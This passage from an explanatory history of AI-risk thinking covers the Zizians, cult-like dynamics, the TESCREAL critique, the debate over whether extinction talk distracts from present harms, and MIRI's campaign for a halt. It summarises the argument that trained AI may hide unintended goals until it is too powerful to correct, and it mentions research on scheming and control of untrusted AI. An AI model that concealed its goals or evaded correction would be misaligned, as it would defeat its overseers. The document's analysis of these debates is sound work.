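The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who gathered around a blogger known as Ziz, and they regard MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. They accused the community's organisations of discriminating against transgender people, using donors' money to pay off someone who had alleged sexual misconduct, and ignoring animals in their plans for Friendly AI. According to Taylor, several of them came masked to a CFAR event in 2019 to hand out pamphlets against both organisations. Venue staff called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested them.

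Ozy Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, reports that Zizians stabbed their landlord with a sword, and that Maximilian Snyder allegedly murdered Curtis Lind, the main witness in the case against several of them. The journalist Ian Leslie describes a gun battle in Vermont that killed a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian, and the fatal shooting of another Zizian's parents at their home in Pennsylvania. Max Read, in a newsletter, writes of "at least six murders". Brennan's phrase, six violent deaths, is more exact, since one of the dead was the Zizian killed in Vermont. The charge against Snyder was still unproven when Brennan wrote in August 2025, and the Pennsylvania deaths alone do not show who was responsible.

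The Zizians are a handful of people from a community whose 2016 survey drew about 3,000 responses, and they had broken with the institutions that critics want to judge by their example. According to Leslie, most rationalists are appalled by them, and Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, compared their beliefs to a doomsday cult's. But they drew on the community's ideas. Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Yudkowsky had told LessWrong's readers in 2010 to ignore blackmail, and the Zizians gave a much more dangerous answer to a similar question. Brennan warns that claims about life inside the group are speculative, because it has no former members to ask.

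### Signs of control

Brennan writes that academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as secondary and blame threats, lack of sleep, social isolation or a manipulative leader. MIRI and CFAR match this description only in part. Taylor reported no threats from MIRI. She had fantasies that one of its executives would have her killed, but she called this an error and would have bet heavily against it. She had no trouble with overwork at MIRI, though she thought CFAR's staff worked too hard around workshops.

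The evidence on isolation is mixed. Taylor, like many others, spent most of her social life inside the community, and she grew distant from old friends and family. A former CFAR employee wrote that his friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he worked there. As for a manipulative leader, Brennan finds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult, spends time with people who disagree with him and has stayed out of efforts to build the community. Some of his admirers were more zealous. Taylor recalls Salamon objecting that Vassar was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and that this might leave the community without an agreed leader. Salamon later said she had been worried about bias.

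Secrecy is the closest match to a sect. Weapons laboratories and technology companies also keep their researchers' projects apart, and anyone who thought a discovery might help to build a dangerous machine would have reason to do the same. But critics wanted to examine the belief that led MIRI to secrecy, and the secrecy made it harder for colleagues to find mistakes in each other's work.

People could leave and criticise the organisations afterwards. MIRI did not press Taylor to sign a non-disclosure agreement, although she says it had pressed people to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute. She published her criticism on the community's main forum, where the head of MIRI wished her well. Still, she had waited about four years, largely because she was afraid.

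Some critics point to ritual. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay by a software engineer, describes the winter Solstice ceremony of December 2025, when nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall. A choir sang, the chandeliers dimmed one by one, and the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold has described his role as that of a "village priest". The ceremony serves some purposes of a religious service, as its founder intended, but attending it does not put anyone under another person's control.

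### Why such groups form

Brennan, a member of the community, interviewed ten people connected with groups on its edges. Some were former partners or family friends, who may have spoken more freely to an insider but whom an insider may also want to protect. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional" but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. One interviewee suspected that rationalists go wrong no more often than other people and are just more interesting when they do. Nobody has compared the rates. Taylor's count of hospitalisations can't be compared with the rate among other people either, because a "social circle" has no definite size.

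Most of Brennan's interviewees rejected the academic view that beliefs are secondary. Researchers at Leverage, who were trying to explain all of human psychology, first used "demons" as a metaphor for harmful mental processes that pass from one mind to another. Many came to take the occult seriously, and rival factions eventually fought each other with rituals. Brennan thinks the rationalist community encourages this by praising people who act on the full implications of an idea, even when that means breaking ordinary rules. The community also attracts people in trouble, because Yudkowsky's essays seem to promise that a better way of thinking will solve their problems and give them a part in saving the world. People who have no money, health or family to fall back on find it hardest to leave a bad group.

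The groups that did well had practical work to do. Members of Benton House, an early shared home for rationalists, learned to drive and found programming jobs. Members of the worst groups analysed one another for hours. One person remembered ten-hour conversations about whether someone who ate the last chip intended to let down their comrades.

Brennan thinks fear of AI makes this worse. People who expect extinction soon may see little point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, and most of them lack the skills for AI research. Some try to repair their own minds so that they can be useful, or attach themselves to anyone who offers them a role in preventing extinction. The belief can do this harm whether or not it is true. Brennan advises readers to distrust long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially those that conclude that only one thing matters. Bostrom's calculations about future lives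 are an example of such reasoning. Brennan still credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI.

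## 2021 to 2026: The charge that the fear rests on a eugenic and utopian ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres criticise the rationalist community's beliefs and their origins, whereas Taylor and Brennan wrote about how its members treated one another. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and later founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and historian who spent years in the movement before turning against it. They argue that the people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of what human minds can do, share an ideology with the people who fear it, and that this ideology descends from eugenics.

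### Seven ideologies in one word

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 while drafting a paper. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's public conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the draft had become unmanageable because every person in it needed so much introduction. Bostrom alone was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism.

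Torres describes Extropianism, which developed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s, as the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarianism, in Torres's account, is transhumanism with special emphasis on an intelligence explosion. Cosmists hope to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Torres presents Rationalism, the attempt to reason better, as preparation for building such a future. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

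The finished paper came out in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members evade accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols, instead of on a machine that is supposed to know everything.

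Karnofsky and Drexler had recommended something similar, because they worried about what a general agent might do. Gebru and Torres also call systems without a defined scope "inherently unsafe", so their paper doesn't support the view that AGI would be harmless.

### The descent from eugenics

In Torres's account, the first wave of eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and other people to have fewer. From the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the possibility of altering people directly. But Torres says that transhumanism began with some of the first-wave eugenicists, who had already asked why they should stop at the best possible human being and had imagined a superior species.

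The biologist Julian Huxley is good evidence for this link. Globaia's digest of the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, the year Huxley published an essay under that title, and the University of Fribourg records that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. His involvement alone doesn't make a cause eugenic, since he was also the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund. The inference is fairer for transhumanism because it shares the aim of his eugenics, to improve the species. Modern transhumanists usually want individuals rather than the state to choose the improvements. Scholars call this "liberal eugenics", and Torres thinks it would restrict freedom in practice. That is a serious argument about human enhancement, but the takeover argument doesn't require anyone to be enhanced.

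Gebru expected the link between eugenics and AGI to be indirect, and was surprised to find it direct. Ben Goertzel, a leading modern cosmist, popularised the term AGI with a 2007 book, and Gebru reads him as wanting AGI in order to create posthuman beings. This is evidence about one founder's motives, but much weaker evidence about those of the engineers who later took up the term. Gebru herself remarks that Goertzel had not been very influential in her part of the field.

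To support the claim about present attitudes, Torres points to leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Torres also cites a 1980s book in which the philosopher Peter Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies. Bostrom's email from the 1990s is similar evidence. A reader may reasonably trust these people less on questions about whose lives matter, though their prejudices have no bearing on the takeover argument.

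### Torres and longtermism

Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they first came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and that their second published paper was a critique of it. They then spent many years among people who worked on existential risk, a group later called "longtermist", a word coined in 2017. In 2021 Torres published essays against longtermism. They say they had been somewhat oblivious to the prejudice in the community while they belonged to it. A former member knows things that an outsider doesn't but may also hold a grudge, so Torres's published quotations are better evidence than their general impressions.

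One of Torres's complaints is that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms, then widened the definition a year later to include utilitarian ones. The 2002 paper, with its category of the "crunch", bears out the first half of this.

Torres also objects that longtermists let tiny reductions in the risk of extinction outweigh the certain deaths of people now alive. On Bostrom's figures, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, so someone who had to choose between doing that and rescuing ten million people from certain death should let the ten million die. This conclusion follows for a person who accepts the figures and cares only about expected value, though Thorstad's correction would reverse it. Torres grants that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, so some longtermists could reject that choice on principle.

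Torres also cites a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed on LessWrong, a choice between torturing one person for 50 years and giving an unimaginable number of people a speck in the eye each. If $N$ people each suffer a harm $\varepsilon$, and the torture does harm $T$, then $N\varepsilon$ exceeds $T$ once $N$ is large enough, so Yudkowsky preferred the torture. Torres finds this way of thinking robotic. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres takes such thought experiments out of context. Moral philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to see where a principle leads, and discussing such a case does not amount to proposing torture.

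### Utopia and apocalypse

Torres divides believers in AGI into "accelerationists", who want it quickly, and "doomers", of whom Yudkowsky is the main example. Torres says both groups imagine people becoming digital, colonising space and living for ever, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists imagine "more or less identical" futures.

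Gebru and Torres compare this pairing of paradise and destruction with Christianity, as Geraci had done for Kurzweil and Moravec. They add that the two go together because a technology powerful enough to remake human existence would also be powerful enough to end it. But it is sensible to believe this of any sufficiently powerful technology, and the belief needs no religious explanation.

They also want to explain why companies are building AGI at all. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but calls the ideology a "no less integral" part of the story. This argument has some merit, since two of DeepMind's founders spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, when hardly anyone was making money from the idea.

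The ideology explains the fear less well. If accelerationists hold the same utopian ideology and are not afraid, the ideology cannot be enough to produce fear. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the two groups judge the takeover argument differently. The ideology does not seem necessary either, unless somebody can show that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio absorbed it before they became worried.

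### What the bundle holds together

Members of the bundle also disagree about whether to speed up AI development or stop it. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had slowed it down are a form of murder. Yudkowsky wants development stopped. Torres can correctly reply that sects that believe in the same heaven often hate each other, but grouping these people under one acronym does not help a policymaker choose between faster development and a halt.

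Many people also appear in the bundle because of whom they associate with. Torres mentions that FHI shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which proves contact and probably influence, but not that someone who donates money for malaria nets wants to re-engineer the universe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Hughes and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Globaia's digest acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. This makes the claim more modest and more plausible, but it also means that a person's place in the bundle is poor evidence of what that person believes.

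The philosopher Seth Lazar complained that the account is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, mention one of these other strands, the problems of control theory that engineers were already discussing in the mid-twentieth century.

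Bristow and his co-authors aim to describe the quarrel between "Ethics", the camp that worries about present harms, and "Alignment", the camp that worries about uncontrollable AI, and to show that the two overlap. They report the TESCREAL charge and the reply from some researchers inside and outside the Alignment camp that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who developed the idea believe. They also report a complaint that critics use words such as "pseudo-religious" in place of arguments. They think the two camps probably quarrel because they disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is. The Alignment camp expects that engineers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the Ethics camp puts the chance of that in the foreseeable future near zero.

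A person can fear a machine takeover without wanting to become posthuman. But Bostrom's largest estimates of the lives at stake depend on a future full of computer minds, and the Singularity Institute's original remedy was a machine that would bring about Utopia. Gebru and Torres's critique applies more strongly to those estimates and that remedy than to the warning about a takeover.

### The lineage as a premise

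Other writers now cite the TESCREAL paper as an established part of the debate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists it among the works that dispute the motives and values behind claims about AGI. In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) goes further, using the ideology's descent from eugenics to explain why AI safety researchers neglect racism against Black people.

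Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The classifiers had instructions to put papers on social bias in language models under ethics unless they treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety, so few papers about race could be counted under safety. The two researchers acknowledge this and offer a measure that avoids the problem. Of the 254 papers in either category that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. That is good evidence of a division between the fields, but not of its cause.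 People who study the internal workings of neural networks might leave race out of their abstracts because of inherited ideas about human worth, or because they think it belongs to another field.

Silva and Oduro also say that the bundle relies on the eugenicists' conception of intelligence, which they used to rank people. The eugenic ancestry comes closest to the takeover argument here, because Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot with Einstein also puts people on a single scale. But he made the comparison to show how little the two differ, and someone who rejects IQ can still ask whether a machine could plan better than people do.

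They also found that 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted AI, which fits badly with the picture of an apocalyptic field. Most of the rest covered how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Researchers who study the existing harms of AI objected that the letter dwelt on speculation and disregarded those harms, which include biased decisions about jobs and credit, misinformation, and the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, about dangers such as biometric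 surveillance, he said that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Undark suggests that companies might like the subject because warning of a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the harms they cause now.

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. The further claim that this would be a bad use of attention depends on how likely extinction is, so evidence of distraction would not show that the risk is small.

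Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe draws public concern away from immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. All then reported how concerned they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every condition, people worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

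The sample was large and the assignment random, so the result is solid for what the two researchers measured. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from it that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong, because participants saw a few headlines once and did not have to choose between dangers. A person can worry more about one without worrying less about another, but legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiments did not test how they divide these, or the effect of years of news coverage. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

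At the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from about 5% to 6%. The growth of safety research therefore did not shrink ethics research at these conferences, but ethics might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money.

The evidence is thinner for politics. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs.

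1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives also dominate debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one kind of risk can increase attention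 to others. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, but judge the argument "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, and most of it holds up, but the California example is weaker than it looks. A governor can veto only a bill that the legislature has passed, so California's lawmakers had spent time on catastrophic risk. The distraction argument depends on whether they would otherwise have spent that time on biased hiring software or on something unrelated to AI, and a list of signed and vetoed bills cannot show which.

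## 2021 to 2026: MIRI gives up on a technical solution and campaigns for a halt

MIRI wants legislators to go much further than the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed, and to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. It came to politics late. When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky hoped to build a Friendly AI himself. From 2013, its researchers worked on the theory they thought anyone would need to build such an AI safely. Around 2020 they stopped expecting that work to succeed in time.

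### A research programme that failed

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme and kept most of it secret. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure developers use to make nearly all of today's AI systems. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time to improve a program's answers, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone what the finished program is doing or why. MIRI wanted engineers to be able to build a capable AI whose thinking they would understand from the start.

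In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had gone about it badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind the project was wrong. They also thought they were working too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI.

An organisation that cared only about keeping its supporters' faith would have had little reason to publish this. But the failure is weak evidence about AI, because a few people tried one approach and kept the work secret, so outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most of other researchers' proposals, and they remained so.

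On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a strategy of "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. He thought that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue what people want, and he advised readers to aim for a more dignified defeat. He even gave dignity a unit. If $p$ is the probability that humanity survives, its log odds are

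$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and a project that raises this number by 1 earns one bit of dignity. Raising $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from a third to a half. The unit lets someone who thinks the situation nearly hopeless count her work as progress. It also conceals how little she may have achieved. With eight billion people alive, the smaller improvement saves 8 million lives on average and the larger one about 1.3 billion.

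*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, called the phrase demotivating and depressing. In card games, playing to your outs means playing as if you will draw one of the few cards that can still win. Yudkowsky had warned against a similar habit in his post, because people who assume away one unwelcome fact soon assume away others. Three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true have a 0.1% chance of all being true.

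Hughes would have seen something close to fatalism here, although Yudkowsky still asked people to work. Not all of his colleagues were as pessimistic. Only five MIRI researchers had answered a survey the year before, and they estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

### From research to a worldwide halt

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky responded in *TIME* to the open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. Researchers normally learn from their failures, but he thought the first failure with a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it.

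He therefore asked for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU (the type of chip companies train AI on), and lower the limit on computing power as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

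Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. His ranking makes sense if superintelligence would certainly kill everybody, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war. But if the risk from AI is 1%, a policy that makes nuclear war a few percentage points more likely could kill more people on average than it saves.

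A halt might also cause deaths by delaying medical progress. One reader who commented on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* feared that restrictions on AI would hold back the treatment of ageing and cause hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths, or even a billion. Yudkowsky himself had once cited 150,000 deaths a day as a reason for haste. At that rate, 1.6 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, equal to about a fifth of the people now alive. If a superintelligence would end death on the day it arrived, and only people now living count, such a halt is worth having only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 20 percentage points. Yudkowsky and the reader disagree about the halt mainly because Yudkowsky thinks it would lower the risk by far more than that, while the reader put the whole risk of ruin at about 1%.

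MIRI (2024) formally adopted the campaign in its mission and strategy update, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that technical researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, but that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article had been *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had opened a Senate forum on AI by asking each guest for a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. MIRI wanted governments to agree to a halt, or at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later. Bourgon admitted that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

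Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote. She thought that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical arguments for regulators and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public. One reader doubted the premise of the change. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds, so their lack of progress was poor evidence that progress was impossible. Physicists had similarly spent decades searching for the ether, the medium they supposed carried light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a strong objection to MIRI's confidence but a weaker one to the halt, because a possible breakthrough is no reason to hurry ahead before it comes.

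MIRI does not want a permanent halt. According to the same update, it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should first make themselves more intelligent, for instance by uploading their minds into computers, and then leave alignment to the improved humans. Moravec and Kurzweil had promised uploading as an escape from death, while Yudkowsky and Soares want it as a way to get better researchers. They still expect a period of danger followed by an age of plenty under the care of transformed human beings, which is the part of their outlook closest to millenarianism. A person can support the halt without sharing their hopes for what comes after it.

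### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In its position paper, *The Problem*, MIRI says it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. The last claim on the paper's list is that governments can avert the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

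They argue that developers grow an AI by training it and do not design its goals. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI that behaves well in training may want something else. They compare this to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food. Humans later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A superintelligence might likewise develop wants that nobody intended and then have no use for people. But engineers can inspect and correct an AI, at least while it is weaker than they are, which natural selection could not do with humans. The argument therefore depends on whether serious faults would stay hidden until the AI was too powerful to correct.

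The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its claim without hedging. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anybody, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they add that they are not exaggerating for effect. They do not claim to know when or how it would happen. They compare their forecast to knowing that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, without being able to predict the path of any molecule. It is certainly possible to predict some outcomes without knowing the details. But physicists trust the prediction about ice because they have a well-tested theory and have watched a great deal of ice melt, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence.

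The treaty they ask for would put all the most powerful AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without being monitored. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because a better method could make a small number of chips dangerous. As in the *TIME* article, states would use force to uphold the treaty if they had to.

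Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had been campaigning on the subject for years, thought the argument was sound and called the book the most important of the decade. *The Guardian*'s reviewer, who had no such stake, praised its clarity but found its conclusions hard to accept.

Lawfare's reviewer credits the book with creative logic and persuasive prose but calls its central thesis "unproven", because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions. This criticism does little to weaken the case for caution, since a government does not need proof before it takes precautions. It is a stronger objection to the book's title, because the claim that everyone *will* die goes beyond giving a reason to worry.

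The same reviewer observes that AI has changed greatly since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism has not. His view may have held steady because events confirmed it, or because no event could change it. MIRI's record on this is mixed. GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic, and the public's reaction to the danger made them slightly less so. Soares gave safety a 5% chance in 2014, raised his estimate above 10% after a conference where leading figures cooperated well enough to impress him, and lowered it again when he lost confidence in them. These changes followed his impressions of people and politics more than any measurement of AI systems.

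Other reviewers dismissed the book, including the science writer Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* and Stephen Marche in the *New York Times*, who compared it to a Scientology manual. Marche's comparison describes how the book sounds but does not address its argument about training. The *Times* has also called Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom".

### A prophecy or a conditional warning

In October 2026 Soares told *The Atlantic*'s chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, that AI had a greater than 50% chance of causing human extinction in less than ten years. He also said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable." Mint reported that he has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He wants governments to stop companies from training general-purpose systems but allow narrow ones for uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

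These statements are consistent with one another and with the book. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might destroy humanity, the probability of extinction within ten years is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{built}),$$

where "built" means that somebody builds a superintelligence in that time. The book is about the last factor, which its authors put close to 1. If it is 95%, then a risk above 50% means that Soares gives more than a 53% chance to somebody building one within the decade. Companies and governments can still change that factor, so he can think extinction probable and also think that people can prevent it.

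His decision not to save for retirement is evidence that he means what he says, though it suggests more certainty than his estimate does. If his estimate is only a little above 50%, he has nearly an even chance of needing a pension. Elon Musk has also told people not to bother saving, but because he expects AI to make everybody rich.

Soares's warning is conditional, but it can still resemble a religious one. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they repent, and God spares them. The philosopher Martin Buber distinguished prophets, who speak to people still able to change what happens, from apocalyptic writers, who describe an end that God has already fixed. By this distinction, the ancient texts Geraci studied are apocalyptic, while Soares's warning is prophetic, like Jonah's.

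The remedies differ more than the warnings do. The Ninevites had only religious authority for believing that repentance could save their city, whereas anyone can see that MIRI's disaster would not happen if nobody built the machine. Outsiders still have to take on trust, or work through for themselves, MIRI's claim that the machine would kill people if somebody did build it.

If a halt succeeded, nobody would learn whether the threat had been real, just as nobody could learn this about the threat to Nineveh once the city was spared. MIRI could claim to have saved the world, and its critics could answer that the world had never been in danger. Events could still refute the book's claim, if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and everyone lived. But nobody can run that test cautiously, and nobody will survive to report the result if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

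### Does such language encourage violence?

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the authorities said he had written about AI's supposed risk to humanity and had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman.

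Jordyn Abrams reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama told a podcast's reporters before the attack that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race", and that the manifesto attributed to him included a list of AI executives to kill. If the manifesto is his, fear of extinction was almost certainly a large part of his motive.

It is much less clear where he got the belief. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Both groups had an obvious interest in saying so. Abrams does not connect him with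 MIRI, and the alarming statements she quotes come mostly from the AI industry, including one from Altman.

Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will take greater risks and accept more extreme actions. She points to the Islamic State, to the Unabomber, who spent nearly twenty years bombing people to bring down modern technology, and to the Zizians, though none of their alleged victims was building AI. These are all cases where violence occurred, but Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and hardly any of them attack anyone. Apocalyptic belief by itself must therefore be a very weak cause of violence. But a belief that makes one person in a million violent would still make a hundred people violent if a hundred million held it.

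She wants people to describe the risks with "facts and not fear", not to hide them. Yudkowsky could not easily follow this advice, because he believes it is a fact that everyone will die. In his 2022 post, he asked whether it was wise to speak plainly when the news might drive some people to desperate acts. He answered that he had tried for years to avoid causing panic and it had not helped. He thought people should discuss the risks openly, even though some listeners might then do harm.

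The LessWrong essay *You can't trust violence* describes people who say that anyone who really believed AI could kill everybody would be bombing AI companies. Its writer, who had warned those companies about a former leader of Stop AI, replies that people worried about extinction have firmly opposed such attacks. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky objects that a belief isn't false just because somebody might use it to justify a crime. He is right that the inference is invalid, but Abrams does not make it.

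He gives two reasons against violence. The weaker is that it would be useless. In a passage that *Taking political violence seriously* quotes, he writes that stopping one executive, researcher or company "does not change where AI is heading", because so many people are working on separate parts of the problem. The essay rejects a comparison between such attacks and killing puppies to cure a child of cancer, arguing that it is much more reasonable to think that killing a researcher would slow the work, perhaps by frightening others. Anyone who believes they have found a target that matters no longer has this reason to refrain from violence. They may be readier to believe it if MIRI has told them that lawful efforts are very unlikely to succeed.

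Yudkowsky's other reason is that a state enforcing a treaty, even with airstrikes, announces in advance what it will punish, so people can avoid punishment by obeying. They have no such way to avoid an attack by a stranger with a petrol bomb. This argument supports the treaty, and it implies that the attack on Altman was wrong even if killing him would have slowed AI down.

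## 2000 to 2026: How far money, careers and media explain the fear

For most of its history MIRI struggled to get politicians to listen. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Around the same time Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room and asked how much time was left. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and thinks people are at last listening to those who know. Critics think a small network of donors paid for this attention.

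Money can make a belief more prominent without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 AI researchers fear an AI takeover, and a foundation hires 100 of them. Everybody on its payroll is afraid of AI, but they all were before they were hired. The foundation's money would explain why the fear gets so much attention, but not why the 500 researchers hold it.

### Who paid for the two institutes

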